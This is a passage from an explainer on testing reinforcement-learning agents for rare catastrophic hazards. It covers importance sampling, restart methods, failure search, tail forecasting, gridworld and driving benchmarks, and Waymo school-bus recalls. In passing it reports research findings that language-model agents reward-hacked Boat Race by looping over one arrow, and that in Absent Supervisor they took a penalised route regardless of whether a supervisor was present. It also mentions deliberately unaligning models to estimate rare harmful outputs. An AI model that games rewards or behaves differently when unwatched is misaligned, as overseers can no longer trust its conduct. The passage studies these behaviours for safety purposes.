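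This would take little compute in LavaGrid. Running 100 episodes on each of the estimated 126 configurations with a single lava tile would take 12,600 episodes.

Staging could also show directly whether an agent repeats rare mistakes, which Shperberg and colleagues' experiments hardly tested. A researcher could place purple lava in the agent's path once, let the agent burn, train it for another 10,000 episodes and then place the same lava there again, instead of waiting for the lava to appear twice by chance. An agent with a table would avoid the lava the second time, but a neural network without one might have forgotten the accident by then.

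The designer has to know what the hazard is and be able to create it in a realistic setting. To estimate the overall risk from the result, the designer also has to know how often the hazard occurs naturally.

### Raising the frequency and reweighting

A researcher can also keep the hazards random but make them more common, then correct for the change. This is called importance sampling. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, used it to estimate the expected return of a fixed policy. If an event has a true probability of ε and the simulator produces it with probability q, each result receives a weight:

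weight if the event occurs = ε ÷ q

weight if it does not = (1 − ε) ÷ (1 − q)

Suppose the simulator raises a hazard from one episode in 10,000 to one in ten. An episode with the hazard then has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.1, or 0.001. In 1,000 episodes, the agent meets the hazard about 100 times. If it fails in 40 of them and in no others, the estimated risk is

40 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00004

or one in 25,000. In an ordinary test of 1,000 episodes, the hazard would probably not have appeared at all.

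Raising the frequency too far can make the estimate worse. If the event can occur at every step of a 100-step episode, the episode's weight is the product of the weights for its steps. With the same change from 0.0001 to 0.1 at each step, an episode without the event becomes very unlikely but receives a weight of about 37,000, so one such episode can dominate the result. Frank and colleagues therefore had their algorithm adjust the frequency as it learned, according to how much the rare events contributed to the policy's value.

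They tested it on a planned telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. Each link failed about once in 1,460 days. In the simplest network, which had nine links and no spare routes, any failure cut off part of the traffic and brought a large penalty. The algorithm raised each link's failure rate to about once in 54 days and quickly settled on an estimate of the policy's value. A standard learning method, with failures occurring at their natural rate, reached the same value only after much longer runs.

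Frank and colleagues assumed that the simulator's user can change the rate of rare events and knows which states are rare events and how probable they are. They also assumed that these events don't depend on the agent's actions. LavaGrid meets these conditions because the program places the lava before the agent moves. Many road hazards fail the last condition, since a driver who follows too closely makes a collision more likely. An error in the assumed frequency causes a proportional error in the estimated risk. If the hazard in the example actually appeared once in 5,000 episodes, the true risk would be twice the estimate.

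Researchers have since applied importance sampling to language models, where the rare event is usually a harmful output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples by sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and reweighting the results. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's weights to make a chosen event more common and tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion. For some of the rarest events, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation needed to alter the model.

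An altered distribution may still miss the event. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that methods that search for triggering inputs often find none for the rarest outputs and return an estimate of zero. They argue that the choice of estimator should depend on the relative harm of underestimating and overestimating a risk. Safety auditors may reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate. Likewise, after a clean gridworld test, reporting the upper limit of 3 ÷ n is safer than reporting zero.

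### Restarting from dangerous states

A program can save the states in which the agent does badly and start new episodes there, instead of changing how often a hazard appears. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a training framework called RARE. As the agent learns, the program archives states that are unfamiliar or where the network's value estimates are inconsistent with each other. At regular intervals, it pauses learning and runs many simulations from each archived state to measure, for example, how often the agent reaches its goal.

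It then estimates the regret of each state:

regret = best result so far from similar states − current result

If the method has never tested a similar state, it treats the best possible result as achievable. It then starts more episodes from states where regret is high, or trains the network more often on steps from episodes that began there. Using regret instead of the raw failure rate matters when some failures are unavoidable. On a map with a narrow passage where even a good driver often crashed, a version without regret spent too much of its training on the passage.

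The main tests used Racetrack, in which a car has to reach a finish line on a grid without hitting a wall, and its attempts to accelerate or brake sometimes fail. On one map, the agent trained with RARE reached the goal with a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Go-Explore, which restarts from the states it has visited least often, and 0.5 for a DQN. Gros and colleagues averaged their results only over training runs in which the agent learned to reach the goal at all, so the averages don't show how often training failed completely.

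RARE needs no prior list of hazards, but it can restore only states that the agent has already visited. If a hazard has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in each episode, there is a 37% chance that it will not have appeared after 10,000 episodes and so will not be in the archive. RARE also needs a simulator that can return to a saved state, or a policy that can get back to it. In LavaGrid, RARE would have to restore the lava as well as the agent's position.

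Restarts improve training, but they don't by themselves measure the overall risk. The researcher also needs to know how often the agent reaches the state it restarts from. If it reaches that state in one episode out of 1,000 and fails in 30% of restarts, the state adds 0.03 percentage points to the risk. The tests in RARE were also too coarse for very rare hazards. Even in the final evaluation, the margin of error for the probability of reaching the goal was 0.01, a hundred times the effect of a hazard that strikes once in 10,000 episodes.

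Related methods keep track of the frequencies. Multilevel splitting, which Parulekar and Liu adapted to language models, breaks a rare event into stages and multiplies their probabilities. A one-in-a-million event, for example, becomes six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance. At every stage, the program discards the samples farthest from the event and makes varied copies of the rest. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that shifts sampling toward partly written outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

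Both methods need a sign that the event is getting closer. LavaGrid gives no sign that lava is about to appear, because the program places all of it at once at the start of the episode.

### Searching for failures

Uesato and colleagues searched for the situations in which an agent is most likely to fail. The final agent failed too rarely to provide examples, so they trained a predictor on earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. The predictor estimates the chance of failure from each starting condition. They drew thousands of starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest estimate, and repeated this until the agent failed.

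| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a simulated car without hitting a wall | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes |
| Keeping a simulated humanoid standing | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes |

For each task, the table shows the median across five agents of the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure. For the humanoid, using the predictor reduced the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, not counting the 70 minutes needed to train it.

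Finding a failure doesn't show how common it is. To estimate the frequency, Uesato and colleagues used the predictor for importance sampling. They drew each starting condition x in proportion to its natural probability times √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted probability of failure, and then reweighted the results. To come within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, importance sampling needed 750 episodes in the driving task, while random sampling needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the numbers were 15,000 and 510,000. The reduction is smaller than in the search for a single failure because a good estimate has to cover every way in which the agent fails.

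The method relies on weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures, a limitation Uesato and colleagues acknowledged. The method also requires a researcher who can choose the starting conditions and recognize a failure.

Guided search is much better suited to finding repeated mistakes than first ones when the hazards are unrelated. In LavaGrid, if an earlier version of the agent burned under a certain code, the predictor could learn to flag that code, and a search would quickly reveal whether the final agent repeats the mistake. The predictor would have almost no information about a code that no version had encountered.

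### Extrapolating from the tail

The last remedy is to forecast failures that have not happened yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of a few hundred or thousand test queries was to produce a particular harmful response. They could calculate a chance as small as one in a million from the model's output probabilities, even if the response never appeared. They then used the highest chances they measured to predict the highest chance among a much larger set of queries.

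They convert each query's probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. For example, if the worst query in 100 has probability 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in queries. The line then predicts 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000.

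Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 in tests of harmful requests, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and a line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which queries were in the test. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that someone has specified the harmful behavior beforehand.

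A smooth tail is a reasonable assumption when the dangerous cases are extreme versions of ordinary ones. In a gridworld, a researcher could calculate the probability that a policy steps onto lava in each configuration and rank the configurations by that probability. But if the hazards are unrelated, an agent that almost never steps onto lava in familiar configurations may still be almost certain to do so in the next new one, and the ten highest probabilities among the familiar configurations could not be used to predict this.

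### Hazards that nobody has listed

Most of these remedies direct effort toward a known danger. A designer must be able to describe a hazard to stage it, and must know its frequency to reweight it. Yang and colleagues' method starts from a rule that decides whether the chosen event has occurred. RARE and guided search don't need a list of hazards, but they learn from states or failures already encountered in training. None of these methods covers a hazard that the designer has not thought of and the agent has never met.

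In the example with 1,000 hazards, suppose the designer lists the 900 most common and the agent passes a separate test on each. The other 100 together still appear in about 0.084% of episodes, or one in 1,185, and only ordinary random episodes can test the agent on them directly. About 3,550 such episodes would give a 95% chance of meeting at least one unlisted hazard. This works only if the simulator contains hazards missing from the list, which it won't if the designer built it from that list.

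## What a gridworld result says about larger systems

A gridworld contains only the hazards its designer put there, so an agent's failures are easy to explain. But the agent's success may depend on conditions that larger systems lack.

Gridworlds provide the strongest evidence about larger systems when an agent fails. In LavaGrid, the agent receives a code for every common hazard and a label for every fatal action, and it can retry without limit. If an algorithm keeps repeating a mistake under these conditions, there is little reason to expect it to work where hazards are hard to recognize and accidents are hard to explain.

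Researchers can also isolate the cause of a failure by changing one condition at a time. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, did this with Boat Race, an environment from the DeepMind suite. The agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The designers want it to complete laps, but it can also collect points by stepping back and forth over one arrow. The language model Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged −9 on the hidden score. Allowing it much longer answers didn't help, but telling it to complete laps raised its score to 22. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a version that reasons at length before answering, scored 48 without being told the goal. Not knowing the task therefore explained about half of the gap between the two models.

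A failure on a grid predicts failure elsewhere only if the same cause exists there. PPO usually stood still in LavaGrid, but it might keep moving on a road if designers had chosen a smaller penalty.

### Conditions that a road does not provide

Success in a gridworld is harder to carry over to larger systems. ShieldPPO's table works in LavaGrid because the agent can recognize a state when it returns to it. An agent that learns from a camera will almost never receive the same image twice, since a color image of 160 by 120 pixels contains 57,600 numbers, each with 256 possible values. A new image would therefore rarely match an entry in a table of exact observations.

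LavaGrid's table can also stay small. An agent can enter a tile from at most four neighbors, so about 500 entries would cover all the estimated 126 configurations with one lava tile.

The safety label is just as important. Suppose a car is traveling at 10 meters per second when a pedestrian steps out 8 meters ahead. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 meters per second squared, it is still moving at about 8.4 meters per second when it reaches the pedestrian. To stop in time, it would have had to be traveling below about 6.8 meters per second when the pedestrian stepped out. The car should therefore slow down before passing anything that could hide a pedestrian, but a label on its last action would not capture this.

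LavaGrid also keeps drawing its lava from the same distribution as the agent improves. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) argues that a driving policy's weaknesses change as it improves. The remaining failures become rarer under the original distribution, and training on a fixed set of dangerous scenes can miss them.

Defenders of gridworlds can point out that a table is only the simplest kind of shield and that Shperberg and colleagues' learned shield still helped in highway driving, although the guarantee against repeated mistakes no longer held there.

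### Language models on the DeepMind suite

Çağatan and Zhao converted the nine environments of AI Safety Gridworlds into text and gave them to four language models released in 2025. Each model played 100 episodes of each environment without any training on it. The prompt showed the grid as rows of characters, identified the agent's symbol, listed the four possible moves and included the model's last four observations and actions. It did not mention the goal, the rewards or any danger.

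The table compares the island environment, where the agent must avoid water, with one where it must get around lava. The best possible scores are about 45 and 40, respectively. The last column is a rough estimate based on the two episodes that Çağatan and Zhao illustrated, a success that scored 40 and a failure that scored −55.

| Model | Island | Lava | Lava episodes that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
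| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.7 | −34.9 | About 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.0 | −34.1 | About 22% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 45.2 | −54.7 | Almost none |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 45.5 | −6.5 | About 51% |

The island scores vary so little that none of the models appears to have entered the water. DeepMind's original agents each entered it more than 100 times while learning. The difference probably comes from prior knowledge. A language model's training text covers water and lava, and may cover these environments too, although Çağatan and Zhao tried to limit this by leaving out the descriptions. LavaGrid's arbitrary codes would remove most of this advantage.

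The models' failures with lava are harder to interpret. In the failed episode, GPT-5-mini miscounted the columns as it moved along below the lava. It reasoned that it was under the gap, but it was still under a lava tile, so its next move up was fatal. In the successful episode, it moved up only after it had passed the lava. Çağatan and Zhao concluded that the model recognized the danger but couldn't reliably work out its own position.

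They didn't count how many failures had this cause, so we can't say what share came from misreading the grid and what share from disregarding danger. Adding the agent's row and column to the prompt would be a simple test. If that prevented most of the deaths, the original deaths would be weak evidence of how the same model behaves when it knows its position.

Even the clearest apparent case of disregard is ambiguous. In an environment called Absent Supervisor, the short route crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, though the hidden score always includes the penalty. All four models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. But the prompt didn't mention the penalty, so they may have had no way to tell that the short route was wrong.

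Misreading the environment can also make a model look safe. One environment tests whether an agent avoids being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best hidden score on it, at 41, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked onto it.

These tests don't measure repeated mistakes in LavaGrid's sense. The prompt contained only recent steps, so a model that died in one episode had no record of that death in the next. Çağatan and Zhao also didn't compare the untrained models with and without history.

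They did vary the length of the history when they trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the environments. In Absent Supervisor, a model that saw its last ten steps settled on the same unsafe route as one that saw only two. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this but didn't prevent it.

Training taught models of every size to get around the lava, but it taught those with up to 7 billion parameters to walk into the water on the island. Entering the water ended the episode, which lost them fewer points than wandering at 1 point per step. Çağatan and Zhao thought the models had probably mistaken water for the goal, since both end the episode. The largest model learned to reach the real goal in one run but not in others.

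This catastrophic mistake recurred because the reward made a quick death score higher than a long search, not because of forgetting. The same was true of Szlak and Shamir's agents that jumped off the cliff. A table of fatal moves would block the mistake, though nobody has tested one in this setting.

### Safe learning from images

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents a benchmark built on the video game Doom to test safe learning in three dimensions. The agent sees only a first-person image. Tasks in the six environments include crossing platforms above lava, descending a cave without a damaging fall, and hitting moving targets without harming bystanders. Each environment has three difficulty levels and a limit on cost.

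Tomilin and colleagues compared six algorithms, training each five times for 500 million steps. The table shows results for five of them in Remedy Rush, where the agent collects healing items and avoids poisonous ones. PPOPID is a Lagrangian method with a more responsive rule for adjusting the penalty, and P3O is another version of PPO with a cost limit.

| Algorithm | Easiest level: return; cost | Hardest level: return; cost |
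|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 50.8; 52.4 | 53.2; 68.3 |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 28.2; 6.8 | 0.01; 0.02 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 36.4; 5.3 | 8.0; 9.7 |
| PPOPID | 38.2; 4.9 | 13.5; 5.1 |
| P3O | 37.9; 4.8 | 14.3; 4.2 |

On the hardest level, the agent whose reward included the cost collected almost nothing, good or bad, which is very close to a policy of standing still. The same happened on the hardest level of another task, where the agent had to carry weapons back to a base. So the inaction that Shperberg and colleagues saw in LavaGrid isn't limited to small grids.

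Keeping the cost low also reduced return more as the levels got harder. On the easiest level, PPOPID's return was 25% below that of the agent that ignored cost. On the hardest level, the return of the best cost-limited method in the table was 73% below that of the agent that ignored cost.

Some of that loss came from poor learning, though, and wasn't necessary for safety. Tomilin and colleagues designed the environments so that an agent can always avoid costs. When they trained PPOPID on the three levels in order, for 100 million steps each, it earned a reward of 18.8 on the hardest level at a cost of 4.9. An agent that spent all 300 million steps on the hardest level earned only 6.7.

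They also estimated how much of the difficulty came from vision, which a gridworld usually leaves out. Coloring each object by type raised PPOPID's return by 21% in one task, with similar penalties for unsafe behavior. In the cave, giving ordinary PPO the distance to every point in the image raised its return by 34%. An algorithm that works on a grid may therefore fail in three dimensions because it can't get enough information from images, even if it handles danger well.

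HASARD provides little evidence about rare hazards. In Remedy Rush, an agent that ignores cost incurs an average of more than 50 units of it per episode, so it has frequent opportunities to learn from harm. None of the six algorithms keeps a record of past mistakes, and the benchmark doesn't separate repeated mistakes from new ones.

### A pedestrian behind a parked truck

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a hazard that was new to the agent. In the driving simulator CARLA, a pedestrian steps out from in front of a parked truck that hid them from the approaching car. The agent receives laser-scanner distances in 36 directions, its speed, and the distance and direction of its goal. Every half second, it chooses one of nine combinations of steering and braking or accelerating.

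Hu and colleagues first trained a version of the deep Q-network on this hazard. It hit the pedestrian in its first encounters and, despite temporary improvements, was still failing in similar ways after extended training. Its reward leveled off and fluctuated.

Their own method, SAGE, lets an expert take over when the danger seems too great. A set of neural networks predicts what will happen next, and the program combines the predicted chance of a safety violation with the networks' uncertainty:

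fear = β × predicted cost + (1 − β) × uncertainty

The expert takes control when fear exceeds a threshold:

threshold = τ_max − ρ × (τ_max − τ_min)

Here ρ rises from 0 to 1 as recent events differ more from the predictions. Suppose β is 0.5, the predicted cost is 0.6 and the uncertainty is 0.4, so fear is 0.5. Suppose also that the threshold can range from 0.3 to 0.7. On a familiar road with a ρ of 0.25, the threshold is 0.6, so the agent keeps control. On an unfamiliar road with a ρ of 0.75, the threshold is 0.4, so the expert takes over. The agent then learns from the expert's actions, giving more weight to those it estimates are better than its own.

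In the CARLA test, the expert was a policy trained on human driving and human corrections. With the expert's help, the agent's reward rose more steadily, and the agent left more time before a potential collision. It drove cautiously at first and faster later. However, Hu and colleagues do not describe measuring a crash rate in this test, so we don't know how many accidents the expert prevented.

The result supports the view that experience alone may not stop an agent from repeating a mistake, but it doesn't show why the ordinary agent kept crashing. The agent may have forgotten earlier crashes or never learned to slow down before the truck. The comparison also favors SAGE, which had access to human knowledge about pedestrians. Giving the ordinary agent the same demonstrations would show whether the timing of the expert's help mattered or only the help itself.

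Hu and colleagues did report collisions in another experiment, which used 500 recorded driving scenes from Waymo. They altered the other cars' behavior to make the scenes more dangerous. On the 100 scenes kept out of training, an agent trained without an expert crashed in 43.8% of runs and the SAGE agent in 13.2%. The SAGE agent drove without the expert's help in this test, so some of what it had learned applied to new scenes. It crashed less often on its training scenes, in 9.1% of runs.

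Hu and colleagues caution that the fear signal may be wrong in highly unusual situations. An idiosyncratic hazard is the most likely cause, because the networks' training included nothing like it.

### An error that returned after a software update

A case similar to the CARLA test happened on a real road in January 2026. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a California school. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car slowed from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. A test that recorded only whether a collision happened would give the car and the human driver the same score.

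Waymo's record with school buses is a better test of whether a fleet can stop repeating a mistake. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove past a stopped school bus. The fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

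NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted in December, describes a defect in which a car that had stopped or was stopping for a bus would sometimes set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo corrected the software, and *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (Khanna, 2025) reported that every affected car had the update by November 17.

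In a late November email (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), the head of NHTSA's defects office cited 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. By late January the district had counted 23, and a district spokesperson told Blad that violations had continued after the recall.

One of them happened on January 12. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, reports that the car stopped correctly and then sent a remote human assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

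Later in 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the incidents known to the regulator had occurred after Waymo completed the update. The Austin figures up to January don't show such a majority, so NHTSA's total must include later incidents or incidents elsewhere. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

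Shperberg and colleagues argue for a shared record on the assumption that once one car has made a mistake, the whole fleet can avoid it. Waymo got its update to every affected car within weeks, but a shared record can prevent a mistake only if each car recognizes that it is in the recorded situation. In the January 12 incident, even a perfect rule against passing a bus with its stop arm out would not have helped, because the assistant's answer indicated to the car that the rule didn't apply.

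The case is limited as evidence. Waymo's software is not a table of past mistakes, and Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the regulator is still trying to identify the causes of the later incidents. The counts also don't show whether the error became rarer, because they don't include how often the cars met a stopped bus, which Waymo says happens thousands of times a week. School buses are common, so the case concerns a familiar hazard that the cars kept mishandling rather than a rare one.

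### What carries over, and how to find out more

The LavaGrid result that carries over best is that a heavy penalty can teach an agent to do nothing. This also happened in HASARD, which uses images instead of codes and a different reward. The claim that ordinary training lets an agent repeat a catastrophic mistake also has some support, since this happened in CARLA and to the language models on the island. But the causes may differ, and a remedy for forgetting won't help an agent whose reward favors dying quickly.

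ShieldPPO's perfect record doesn't carry over to larger systems, because it depends on exact recognition and correct labels. The tenfold speedup from a shared table disappeared in the highway simulation, and the ranking of the other algorithms changed in Safety Gym.

The comparisons so far change too many things at once. CARLA differs from LavaGrid in its observations, its movement and its hazards, so a different result can't tell us which difference mattered. A better experiment would start from LavaGrid and change its favorable conditions separately:

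- replace the code with an image in which each hazard has its own appearance
- report only the crash, without labeling the action that caused it
- let the agent move continuously instead of from tile to tile

Changing or keeping each condition gives eight versions of the environment. A researcher could run ordinary PPO, a table, a learned shield and a hybrid shield in all eight, with the same hazard frequencies and penalty. Ten runs of each method in each version would make 320 in total. Staging every hazard twice would measure repeated mistakes directly. If the table lost its advantage when images replaced the codes, that would mean the original result depended mainly on exact recognition. If the learned shield kept most of its advantage in all eight versions, researchers would have much better reason to expect it to help outside a gridworld.

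A fleet operator could make a similar comparison by running the old and new software through the same recorded encounters with school buses, then varying the light, the lanes and the behavior of other drivers. If the new software had no violations in 300 independent encounters, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 1% for encounters of that kind. The test would have to include the remote assistants, because on January 12 the car stopped correctly and one of them gave the wrong answer.
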